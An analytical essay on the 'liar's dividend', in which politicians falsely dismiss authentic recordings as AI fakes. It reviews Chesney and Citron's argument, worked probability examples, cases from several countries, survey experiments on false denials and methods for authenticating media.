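# The liar's dividend: is eroded trust the main harm AI does to elections?

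## What the liar's dividend is and what is claimed about it

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by claiming that real, damaging evidence is fake. The lie is plausible because the public knows that software can now fabricate convincing recordings. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that AI produced the audio, and some listeners will wonder whether it is real. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018), two American law professors, coined the term in a draft of *Deep Fakes*, an article that the *California Law Review* published in 2019.

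The idea has since become central to arguments about AI and elections. Many people expected fabricated recordings to deceive voters in 2024, a year full of national elections. Afterwards some researchers, including the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London, found little sign that AI fakes had changed votes, and concluded that the harm was confusion and lost trust instead. This is a claim about which of several harms is largest, so assessing it requires first distinguishing those harms.

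A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The name comes from pornographic face-swap videos posted on Reddit in 2017, and Chesney and Citron widened it to cover any highly realistic digital falsification. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, point out that deepfakes are fake in two ways, because they depict events that never happened and also pass for something a camera or microphone captured. The robocalls that reached New Hampshire voters before the 2024 primary, in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home, were fake in both ways, unlike a painting of an imaginary battle, which is fake only in its content.

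A cheapfake is real material made misleading by ordinary editing or a false caption, without AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) introduced the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to argue that deceptive media never required machine learning. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives the example of a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the clip that "did the most work" in India's 2024 campaign was a genuine speech by a senior minister, cut to reverse its meaning.

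Cheapfakes complicate the claim that AI created the liar's dividend. Even before AI, people could say that a tape was doctored or a quotation cut. AI may have given them a denial they can use for almost any recording, including a long, uncut one with clear sound.

### Chesney and Citron's argument

Most of *Deep Fakes* is about deception. Chesney and Citron discuss blackmail, sabotage of rivals, riots and diplomatic crises as well as elections. Their main worry about elections is that an attacker could release a damaging fake of a candidate too late for the victim to debunk it. Their example is the Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron in the French election of 2017, which mixed altered documents with stolen ones. It failed, partly because the documents came out early enough for Macron's team and the press to expose the flaws. A better-timed operation with a convincing video might have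 succeeded, and they thought such interventions "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

The liar's dividend comes last in this catalogue, as a harm "different in kind". Every earlier harm depends on an audience believing that a fake is real. Chesney and Citron see two ways in which deepfakes also help people who lie by denying something that did happen.

One way is for the accused person to produce altered video or audio that appears to contradict the accusation. Chesney and Citron call this a high-risk strategy, since getting caught would presumably make matters worse. They think it is less risky when the media are not involved and nobody on the other side has the technical means to detect the forgery, so they expect it mostly where the accused has far more resources than the accuser.

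The other way requires no fake. An accuser presents an authentic recording, and the accused person says it is fake. The audience already knows from news stories or official warnings that software can fake recordings convincingly. Listeners usually cannot settle the matter by examining the clip more closely, and knowing about fakes can make them doubt a genuine recording as easily as a fabricated one. Some therefore give weight to the denial, and the accused person escapes part of the blame.

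Chesney and Citron therefore conclude that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Teaching people to be wary is the obvious defence against deception, but on their account it also makes liars more believable when they dismiss real recordings as fake.

The conclusion is too strong. It follows if education teaches only that any recording might be fake, but not if it improves discernment, the ability to tell authentic from fabricated material, because people with that ability will also recognise false denials more often. Chesney and Citron do not separate these two kinds of education. Their argument, a forecast from 2018, also depends on listeners giving weight to false denials, and they had no data on whether listeners do.

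They connect the forecast to a wider decline that they call "truth decay", in which false claims spread through social networks, play on people's biases and crowd out shared facts. They note that distrust of traditional news was already rising and that "fake news" had become a stock reply to damaging reports. They expected "deep-fake news" to replace it. If people stop believing what they see and hear, truth becomes a matter of opinion and power moves to whoever has the most prominent opinions, which benefits leaders with authoritarian tendencies.

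The last factor is motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting welcome information and finding fault with the rest. Knowing that deepfakes exist may give people a convenient excuse to dismiss a true recording they dislike. Education, by contrast, leads people to doubt recordings of politicians on every side, not just those that hurt a politician they favour. False denials should work on most audiences if this general scepticism drives the dividend, but mainly on a politician's own supporters if motivated reasoning does, and those supporters might have found another excuse anyway.

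The denial does not have to convince anyone completely. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes the same tactic in war-crimes trials, where a commander shown giving an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the audio. The paper notes that this claim can have procedural value without persuading the judges. Similarly, a candidate may need only to keep enough supporters unsure until polling day.

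### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt a politician can exploit by denying that a video is real. A viewer thinks it 50% likely that the politician did something disgraceful. If the politician did it, there is a 20% chance that a real video would surface. If not, there is at most a 20% chance that a convincing fake would surface. A video appears, and the viewer cannot tell by looking whether it is real.

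In a hypothetical group of 1,000 politicians in this position, 500 are guilty, and real videos surface of 100 of them. How much a viewer should believe any one video depends on how many fakes surface of the 500 innocent politicians.

| Chance of a fake if the politician is innocent | Real videos | Fake videos | Belief in guilt after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 5% | 100 | 25 | 80% |
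| 20% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If *f* is the chance of a fake, the viewer's belief after the video is (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × *f*). In the bottom row, the video doesn't change the viewer's belief.

The clip is the same in every row. Only the viewer's estimate of *f* differs, and that estimate may be wrong. Someone who has read a lot of alarming coverage might assume 5% when the true figure is 0.2%, and would doubt an authentic video far more than the facts justify. The philosopher Don Fallis made the underlying point in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), which argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He compares them to harmless king snakes coloured like venomous coral snakes, which make the colouring a less reliable sign of venom as they become more common.

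Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that how much a viewer should doubt a video depends on the propensity for relevant, convincing fakes to appear. That propensity depends on people's ability and motive to make such fakes and on other people's efforts to remove them. Harris notes that most existing deepfakes were pornographic, and these are little evidence of whether a video of a politician's speech is fake. Far more people have a motive to fake a politician using a slur than one uttering a platitude, so reasonable doubt falls most heavily on damaging recordings, which are the ones a guilty politician wants to dismiss.

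Harris also thinks the problem is limited, because viewers can consider where a video comes from. Suppose, in the example, that a broadcaster airs every real video and stops nine out of ten fakes. The 5% chance of a fake drops to 0.5% for videos on that channel, and belief rises back to about 98%, but only among viewers who trust the broadcaster.

Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that an incriminating video of a politician is real, and the politician then says it is fake. If guilty and innocent politicians are both certain to say this, the denial carries no information and the viewer should stay at 80%. A denial is evidence of innocence only to the extent that guilty politicians hold back from making one. If fear of exposure kept half of them silent, while every innocent politician spoke up, the denial would lower the viewer's belief from 80% to 67%. As false denials become safer, more guilty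 politicians make them, so each denial should count for less.

A false denial might still help a politician for any of three reasons. It might remind viewers that deepfakes exist and so raise their estimate of *f* from 0.2% towards 5%, in which case a newspaper article about deepfakes could have had the same effect. It might give people who already wanted to acquit the politician a way to justify doing so. Or listeners may treat a firm denial as better evidence than it is. We cannot tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right, and only the first depends directly on how common people think fakes are.

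Starting beliefs also make a large difference. Suppose a supporter begins at 10% and an opponent at 90%. When fakes are rare (0.2%), the video brings the supporter to 92% and the opponent to nearly 100%, so they roughly agree. When both think the chance of a fake is 5%, the supporter ends at 31% and the opponent at 97%. They disagree even though neither has reasoned in a biased way, because the video is now too weak to overcome the supporter's initial belief.

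Darapaneni and colleagues build a similar model for political recordings in general. They assume a detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If one circulating recording in ten is synthetic, a recording that passes the detector has a 97% probability of being genuine. If three in ten are synthetic, the probability is 88%. They define the liar's dividend as the remaining doubt, 3% or 12%. That seems to me the wrong use of the term, because the doubt applies to every recording that passes, whether or not anyone denies that it is genuine. The doubt is better described as something a liar can exploit. They concede that the model assumes voters update their beliefs as the formula prescribes, and that real voters mostly do not.

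### Three effects and one comparison

Discussions of deepfakes in elections often confuse three effects. Persuasion by fakes is a change in people's beliefs or votes because they take fabricated material as real. The liar's dividend is what a person gains by falsely denying that a particular item is authentic. Diffuse distrust is a general loss of confidence in recordings, news or institutions that isn't tied to any particular disputed item. The introduction to *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* mentions all three and says the liar's dividend may worsen diffuse distrust.

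A general loss of trust and a politician's gain from a false denial can occur separately. Voters might grow suspicious of all video without any politician benefiting. A denial might also rescue one politician without reducing general trust. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that false deepfake claims raised a politician's perceived leadership ability, while Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media.

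The strong form of the claim is that diffuse distrust does more harm to elections than persuasion by fakes. A weaker form is that diffuse distrust and the liar's dividend together do more harm than persuasion by fakes. Chesney and Citron did not make either claim. They listed the harms without ranking them, and they took very seriously the risk that a fake could swing an election. Darapaneni and colleagues come closer when they write that the harm lies in voters being "licensed to disbelieve the genuine".

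To show that a fake persuaded voters, researchers need to know who saw it, whether they believed it, and whether they then voted differently from similar people who had not seen it. To show a liar's dividend, researchers need to compare a politician's support after a false denial of an authentic recording with support after silence or an apology. They can do that in an experiment, but an experiment cannot show how often politicians try the tactic in real campaigns or how often it works.

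Diffuse distrust is the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires surveys that ask the same questions over several years, and a way to separate the effect of AI from the decline in trust that began before deepfakes existed. A fall in trust is also not necessarily a harm. If fakes appear as often as real videos, the viewer in the example is right to put the chance that a video is real at 50%. People who become more doubtful of fakes but not of authentic recordings have become better at telling the two apart.

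Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that the loss is large. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes may cause viewers who take videos at face value to be wrong more often, but argue that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. Diamantis and colleagues go further and expect people to judge video better, even as they trust it less. They point out that courts have long dealt with easily falsified evidence, such as oral testimony, by probing its context, and they expect the public to learn the same habit. I find this more convincing for a jury, which has weeks and opposing lawyers, than for a voter who sees a clip two days before an election.

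The two effects would be hard to compare even with good evidence on each, because votes changed and trust lost have no common unit. Finding that fakes changed few votes would not show how much damage distrust did. The effects also influence each other. Viewers who doubt real videos also doubt fake ones, so a sceptical public helps an innocent politician targeted by a fake. In the example, belief in that politician's guilt reaches 80% instead of 99%. Distrust could therefore partly explain why persuasion was weak in 2024. Successful deception can also reduce trust. Chesney and Citron imagine a fake video of FBI agents discussing how to abuse their authority, which would damage trust in the FBI among people who believed it. Counting that damage only as an effect of distrust would understate the harm done by persuasion.

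## How politicians have dismissed real evidence as AI

Politicians call things AI in several different situations. Some are denying their own conduct, which is the case Chesney and Citron had in mind. Others are trying to discredit a rival's real success, or complaining about AI fakes in general without naming one. Some have correctly identified a fake, and in several disputes nobody has established who is right. Accurate and unresolved denials don't count as examples of the liar's dividend, however suspicious they look.

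### Denying one's own conduct

The clearest American case involves text rather than a recording. In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written dozens of offensive comments on a pornography forum, calling himself a "black NAZI" in one of them. Robinson blamed AI. *'Not the AI election'*, a review of the campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that an expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible" (Tuquero, 2024).

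The dates of the comments are strong evidence against Robinson's denial. They were posted between 2008 and 2012, long before software could write convincing posts. CNN had also linked the account to him through its username, an email address and details of his life. To fake the comments later, a forger would have had to insert them into the forum's old pages and make them match accounts on other sites. Robinson stayed in the race and lost by about 15 points.

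Donald Trump had tried a similar denial in December 2023. The Lincoln Project, a group of conservatives opposed to him, released a montage of his gaffes, and Trump said the group had used AI to make him look bad. He could fairly have complained that the montage showed only his slips, but PolitiFact found that the clips were real. They came from public appearances, so anyone could compare them with the original footage.

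An Indian case is harder to classify. In April 2023 a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party released two audio clips of a voice that sounded like Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the state of Tamil Nadu. The speaker accused people in the minister's own party of corruption. Thiaga Rajan called the clips fabricated and pointed to how easily software can clone a voice. Specialists who analysed the clips for the news site Rest of World could not settle whether someone had tampered with the first, but they judged the second authentic, so his denial of that one was probably false. Within weeks the state government moved him from finance to a less powerful ministry.

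The evidence is weaker in a Nigerian case from early 2026. A South African influencer, Leshaan Da Gama, posted a video of Senator Adams Oshiomhole caressing a woman's feet on a private jet, and the senator's media aide said that AI had generated it. *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated*, by the Nigerian fact-checking organisation DUBAWA, concludes only that the video is "likely real", despite its title. Da Gama had deleted the original post, so DUBAWA examined the fragments still available. One detection tool found no trace of AI and another was inconclusive. Da Gama did not answer DUBAWA's message, though news outlets reported that she had insisted on Instagram that the video was real. The aide's denial was therefore probably false, but DUBAWA did not prove that it was a lie.

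In May 2025 the French president's office abandoned a denial much faster. An Associated Press (AP) camera had filmed Brigitte Macron apparently pushing her husband in the face as their plane's door opened in Hanoi. A French political journalist told the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, for *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?*, that a senior adviser to Emmanuel Macron had at first suggested to reporters that the video might be AI-generated. After AP published the full footage, Macron's office acknowledged that it was genuine and said it showed a private moment between the couple.

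Nobody outside the palace knows whether the adviser was lying. The misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told RTÉ that the staff may have known the truth and tried to cover it up, or may simply have thought the scene too unlikely to be real. The second explanation is quite plausible, because only weeks earlier a viral hoax had accused Macron of handling a bag of cocaine at a diplomatic meeting. A government that is the target of fabrications will sometimes mistake a genuine video for a fake and deny it without lying.

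In September 2025, Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House was probably AI, and argued that the windows do not open. A White House official had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump's denial is puzzling because nobody had accused him of anything, so he had little to gain from it. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. That remark was about a hypothetical event and may have been a joke. It shows that he understood the tactic, and people often cite it as an open admission of the strategy, but the window video is poor evidence that he was using it.

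### Discrediting a rival's crowd

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris held a rally at an airport near Detroit. A few days later Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of the event and that nobody had been there. PolitiFact found that other images corroborated the photograph. Thousands of people had attended, and news photographers and television crews had recorded the crowd from other positions.

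Trump falsely dismissed a real photograph as AI, but he was not escaping blame, because the photograph showed nothing he had done. His claim made Harris look unpopular and accused her of fraud, for which he argued she should be disqualified. Had voters believed him, it would mainly have hurt Harris, whereas a politician who denies a scandal is trying to keep support he already has. We therefore cannot learn much about claims like this one from experiments on scandals.

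### Claims that name no item

After riots in French cities in October 2026, Trump blamed Muslim migrants for the violence. Macron replied that foreign leaders were exploiting the unrest and that people had seen AI-generated images of "scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to an AP report published by ABC News, *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

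Macron may well have been right. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites *Le Monde*'s reporting that allegedly AI-generated pictures, including one of a demonstrator in a Pink Panther costume, circulated beside genuine footage of looting. In AP's account, Macron doesn't call any particular authentic video fake or deny that the riots took place. But his claim is so broad that viewers must decide which images it covers. Someone who wants to disbelieve a genuine clip of a burning shop can apply Macron's remark to it, and fact-checkers can't refute Macron on that clip because he never mentioned it. Popular AI sensibly proposes that officials name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and issue a correction if the claim turns out to be wrong.

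### Unsettled disputes and real fakes

Muharrem İnce quit the 2023 Turkish presidential race after an explicit video circulated, which he called a deepfake. Whether the video was real matters greatly, though Liberty Nation, an American opinion site, argues that it does not, because invoking AI lets a politician avoid accountability either way. If the video was fabricated, İnce was the victim of the attack that Chesney and Citron feared most, and if it was authentic, he told a lie that failed to save his candidacy. Liberty Nation also mentions Freddy Ñáñez, the Venezuelan communications minister, who questioned American footage of a strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Outsiders had no independent recording of the strike to compare with the American footage.

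The American midterms of November 2026 brought many warnings about false denials. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, said that bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake is a greater worry than AI media duping people. Walker (2026) reports his view in the Axios article *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, but gives no example of anyone dismissing real evidence this way.

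The main example in Walker's article is an AI-generated advertisement run by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. In it, an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered statements that Talarico had made about sex, God and Christianity, with some of the wording changed and context left out. Talarico could honestly dismiss the video as AI, which might draw attention away from things he did say. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought Paxton would have done better to use the quotations on their own.

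A second dispute about Talarico resembles a liar's dividend but is not one. In October 2026, after he had been out of public view for nine days, an activist posted a 47-second phone recording in which a woman at an Ohio mental health clinic seemed to confirm that he had been a patient. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) reports that the clinic said it had never treated him and that Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio. In the statements it quotes, neither he nor the clinic calls the recording AI. They deny what the woman said, which could be false even if the call was genuine. *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026) also mentions *New York Times* footage of him at home with the flu, as his campaign had said.

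### How a disputed item is authenticated

The most persuasive check is independent evidence of the same event. It settled the dispute over Harris's crowd because faking pictures from several rival news organisations and silencing thousands of witnesses is much harder than faking one photograph. This method fails for private conduct. There was apparently only one camera on the senator's jet, and the people who could say what happened had reasons to take sides. Leaked audio of a conversation between two people is even harder to check, because the only other witness is often the person who leaked it.

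When no second recording exists, investigators look for the original file. Cameras and phones store details such as the recording time and device model, and a first-generation copy preserves fine patterns of sensor noise or background sound that editing can disturb. Social media platforms usually compress uploads and strip out much of this information. The person who made the recording may have deleted the file, as Da Gama did with her post, or may refuse to hand it over for fear of being identified. Even a perfect original may prove that a phone call took place without proving that what the speaker said was true.

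Provenance records are meant to solve the problem in advance. A camera that supports them computes a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key when it takes the picture. Anyone can later recompute the code and check it against the signature, and even one altered pixel causes a mismatch. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change. But most recordings have no such record, and a platform may remove it during upload. A hidden camera like the one DUBAWA's specialists suspected is unlikely to sign its footage. A valid signature also shows only that the file has not changed since signing, so someone could obtain one for a deepfake by filming it on a screen with a signing camera.

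Popular AI notes that since August 2026, European Union law has required providers of certain generative systems to mark their output as synthetic in a machine-readable form. A mark can confirm that a video is fake, but the absence of one does little to help a witness show that a video is genuine, because forgers can use tools that do not comply.

Detection software is the remaining option and the weakest. It looks for statistical traces left by AI generators and reports a score. In 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a genuine café video to disprove rumours of his death. One detector rated it "96.9% AI", according to Βλαχάκης (2026) in *«Είναι AI»*, an article on a Greek technology blog, but other tools contradicted the score. General chatbots are no substitute for detectors. When the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in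 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

Disagreement among detectors especially helps a liar, because he can choose which result to publish. Suppose each tool wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, the rate that Darapaneni and colleagues assumed in their model. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tools flags a genuine recording is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 19% with four tools and 40% with ten. Real tools probably share many of their errors, which would lower these figures, but a politician can try many detectors. Inspection by eye has become similarly unreliable. DUBAWA cited consistent lighting and the absence of blurred fingers as signs that the senator's video was real, but good generators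 now usually get lighting and fingers right.

Journalists, unlike courts, cannot make someone testify under oath about whether a recording is real. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, because he is famous and a frequent target. Βλαχάκης recounts that the judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath. A politician who makes the same suggestion at a press conference can drop the matter once the press stops covering it.

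### Attempts, gains and missing cases

None of the false denials described above demonstrably helped the politician involved. Robinson lost, but he was already behind in the polls, and he might have lost by more if he had confessed. Trump won in 2024 after making two false claims about AI, but many larger factors influenced that election. In Nigeria, DUBAWA found the senator's supporters repeating that his video was fake, while critics mocked the statement. Those supporters may have defended him whatever his aide said.

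No one appears to have made a complete count of false denials. Researchers at Purdue University keep a database of political deepfakes, most of which Tuquero describes as satire, but it doesn't cover authentic material that someone has called fake. To calculate a useful rate of false denials, researchers would also need to know how many damaging, authentic recordings came out, including those whose subjects apologised or kept quiet.

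The known cases are not a representative sample. Fact-checkers can expose a false denial only when they have enough evidence to contradict it, so the public record overrepresents denials that failed. A more successful lie would leave the dispute unsettled, like the one over İnce's video, or persuade an editor not to publish the story. There is also a bias toward overcounting, because journalists looking for examples of a fashionable idea have reason to report even trivial ones, such as a remark about a White House window.

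## Whether calling real evidence fake wins back support

To test whether a false denial wins back support, researchers show everyone the same true story about a politician, give randomly chosen groups different replies from him, and compare how much each group supports him afterwards. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported the first such experiments in *The Liar's Dividend*, and these remain the main evidence on the size of the dividend.

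### Five experiments on old scandals

Schiff and colleagues surveyed 15,287 American adults online in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022, with hypotheses registered in advance. Each respondent learned of a real incident in which a politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity, gender or identity. The politicians were two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin, none of whom was in office or running for it. In Studies 1 and 4, some respondents watched a roughly ten-second clip and others read a transcript of it. The other three studies used only text.

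The politician then either said nothing or gave a reply that the researchers had modelled on things real politicians have said. The researchers tested two ways of claiming that a story is fake. In the first, informational uncertainty, the politician denies the story by claiming that nobody can know what is true any more. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, gives the wording as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the second, oppositional rallying, the politician blames opponents and the media and calls on supporters to unite, with lines such as "my opponents would say anything to hurt me". Study 3 left out the silent response and compared informational uncertainty with an apology and with a simple denial that did not mention misinformation.

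Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The researchers combined the four answers into an index and reported changes in the index in units of standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers among respondents. Political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.1 SD small and 0.2 SD medium. Respondents also answered questions about their belief in the scandal and trust in the media.

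### Gains against written reports

The table shows how much more support a politician had after claiming that the story was fake than after silence, in SD.

| Study and form of evidence | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (February 2021), text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Study 4 (November 2022), text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5 pooled, text | 0.17 | 0.21 |
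| Study 1, video | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Study 4, video | no clear gain | 0.14 |

Both strategies worked against text stories. In Study 1, about 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a claim of misinformation. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%. These are large drops for a reply of a few lines, but the effect was not always as strong. In Study 2, informational uncertainty raised support for the politician by only 0.08 SD, which was borderline statistically significant.

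Both strategies raised average support in every group, although the researchers had expected oppositional rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and informational uncertainty mainly on independents. Oppositional rallying raised support by 0.28 SD among the politician's own party and by 0.17 SD among the rival party, so motivated reasoning by loyal supporters cannot be the whole explanation.

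These averages don't show a difference between parties that matters in an election. For Study 4, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports that 23% of people in the politician's own party said they would support him if he stayed silent, compared with 40% after informational uncertainty and 36% after oppositional rallying. In the rival party, the figures were 3%, 6% and 4%, but the share who strongly refused support dropped from 72% to 55% and 59%. Studies 1 and 5 followed the same pattern, with almost no growth in the number of rival partisans willing to support him. A false denial seems to bring back a politician's own voters and make his opponents less hostile, without winning many of them over.

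The setting favoured the liar in some ways. Respondents read his reply moments after the scandal and gave their opinion immediately, and in most of the comparisons no journalist or opponent answered him. In a campaign, the reply may come days later, when people have already formed a view, and reporters will contest it. Schiff and colleagues accept that their results may therefore overstate real effects. But real politicians also repeat their denials, and friendly media amplify them. The experiments can't show which of these matters more. They also can't show how people would react to a politician they love or hate, or to a more serious scandal than an offensive remark.

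### Whether people believed the denial

Voters can support a politician without thinking he is innocent. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, support rose after the politician claimed the story was misinformation, but belief in the scandal did not clearly change. Belief may have seemed unchanged because the question asked whether respondents believed "the story about the politician", which some may have taken to include his claim that it was false.

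In Study 5, the researchers instead asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% agreed, compared with 36% of those who saw the informational uncertainty reply and 35% of those who saw the oppositional rallying reply. On this better measure, the denials did make some people doubt a true report.

Even when nobody had disputed an accurate report, only 44% of respondents believed it. The researchers had kept cues about the news source to a minimum, so respondents had little except the words to judge it by. Readers of a real scandal usually know who reported it and what the evidence is. When Mark Robinson blamed AI for his forum posts, CNN had already published the details that tied him to the account. The experiments therefore apply best to thinly sourced reports, which are the easiest to deny convincingly.

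A single denial left general trust in the media unchanged in all four studies that compared it with silence. Only 23–33% of respondents trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. In Study 3, trust was 0.12 SD lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 SD lower after a simple denial. The most likely reason is that an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

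### Whether an ordinary denial would do as well

The most important comparison for a claim about AI comes from Study 3, run in October 2021 with 2,996 people. If politicians benefit because the public knows that fakes are common, a reply that reminds people of misinformation ("informational uncertainty") should work better than a simple denial. This reply gained the politician 0.10 SD over an apology, but its 0.06 SD lead over a simple denial was not statistically significant (p = 0.167).

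Schiff and colleagues offer two readings. One is that the liar's dividend is no larger today than it has always been, in which case mentioning misinformation adds little to a simple denial. The other is that people already have misinformation in mind, so even a simple denial works better than it once did. We can't tell from Study 3 which is right, because nobody ran the same experiment thirty years ago for comparison.

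A third possibility is that mentioning misinformation does help, but the study was too small to show it. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.15 SD, so the true advantage could be nothing or almost as large as the gain over silence in the other studies. The result doesn't establish that the two denials work equally well, and it gives no positive evidence that awareness of fakes is what makes a denial work.

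Among supporters of the rival party, oppositional rallying worked better on people who were less familiar with deepfakes. Chesney and Citron would have predicted the reverse, because they argued that awareness of deepfakes drives the liar's dividend. But this was a secondary finding in one of many subgroups that the researchers examined, so it may be due to chance.

Study 3 also used only text, and the politician blamed misinformation in general without saying that AI had made anything. A politician could have given much the same reply before generative AI existed. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to show people an authentic recording and compare the effect of a politician replying "that is a deepfake" with the effect of replying "that never happened". None of the experiments described here did this.

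### Whether video still protects against denial

Schiff and colleagues expected denials to work less well against video, because people think of video as hard to fake. In Study 1, neither informational uncertainty nor oppositional rallying helped a politician whose remarks respondents had watched, and both worked less well than against text, by a statistically significant margin. In Study 4, an exact repeat 21 months later, informational uncertainty again didn't help, but oppositional rallying raised support by 0.14 SD.

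The researchers suggest several reasons for the exception. Deepfakes had become better known. In Study 1, 22% of respondents had never heard of them, compared with 8% in Study 4. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger than usual. Its respondents came from a different survey company and were much more attentive; 96% passed both attention checks, compared with 44% in Study 1. In a 2024 commentary for Brookings, the researchers warned that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

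"Three out of four" may overstate the protection even in 2022. The researchers had planned to combine the two strategies but separated them after reviewers asked for more detail. With the strategies combined and the question about donations left out, the gain against video in Study 4 was 0.11 SD, which was statistically significant and about half the 0.23 SD gain against text.

Part of the gap between text and video may also come from the politicians' replies. A politician facing a written report said only that it was false, while one facing a video called it a deepfake, which implies that someone fabricated it. Respondents may have rejected the deepfake claim because it was bolder, whatever they thought of video as evidence. If people do disregard such claims, an innocent politician who truthfully calls a video fake may get no benefit either, as Schiff and colleagues point out.

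*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) provides more recent evidence. In an online German-language experiment in early 2024, 182 people watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring words during a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a reply in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. The deepfake reply used the informational uncertainty strategy, which had failed twice against video in the American studies.

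This time, calling the video a deepfake earned higher ratings than apologizing. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, while Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants also became more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey.

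This result doesn't show that video has stopped protecting against false denials. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work also admits to it, which may do more harm than silence. The gap in perceived leadership was close to one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gap in support between a claim of misinformation and an apology in Study 3, which suggests that the confession was unusually damaging. The researchers' own analysis also supports this reading, since the belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the average difference of 1.22 points. Because the experiment didn't include a politician who stayed silent, it can't show whether the deepfake claim won anything back or merely avoided the harm of confessing.

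The participants were also far from typical voters. Most were students, and they were watching unfamiliar foreign politicians speak in English. Slurred speech may be harder to judge in a second language than an offensive remark. Still, the experiment shows that people will revise their view of a genuine video on the politician's word alone. Those who read Phelan's apology were on average undecided about whether the clip was manipulated, even though he had accepted that it was real.

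An experiment in the Netherlands supports this point about belief. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It’s Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people an authentic video of the European politician Frans Timmermans speaking about the European Union's climate plans. Some then read an invented fact-check saying either that the video contained errors or that it was a deepfake. Both versions made the video less credible. The effect lasted at least three days, and a fact-check first shown three days after the video also reduced its credibility. This partly answers the worry that such effects vanish within minutes.

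The deepfake accusation was the less convincing of the two, and its effect was somewhat uncertain. Three of the five groups had seen no fact-check at the first stage, so they should have rated the video alike. The group that read the deepfake accusation rated the video significantly lower than two of those groups did, but not the third. Neither accusation changed support for the climate plans. People can trust a recording somewhat less without changing their opinion, just as respondents in the American studies became more supportive of a politician without clearly changing their minds about what he had said.

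Some viewers doubt a real video even without a denial. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked people to tell authentic political videos from deepfakes, and found that they often mistook a real video for a fake when it showed a politician of their own party in a scandal. For these viewers, a deepfake claim confirms a suspicion they were already inclined to have. That may be why oppositional rallying, which appeals to party loyalty, was the only strategy that worked against video in Study 4.

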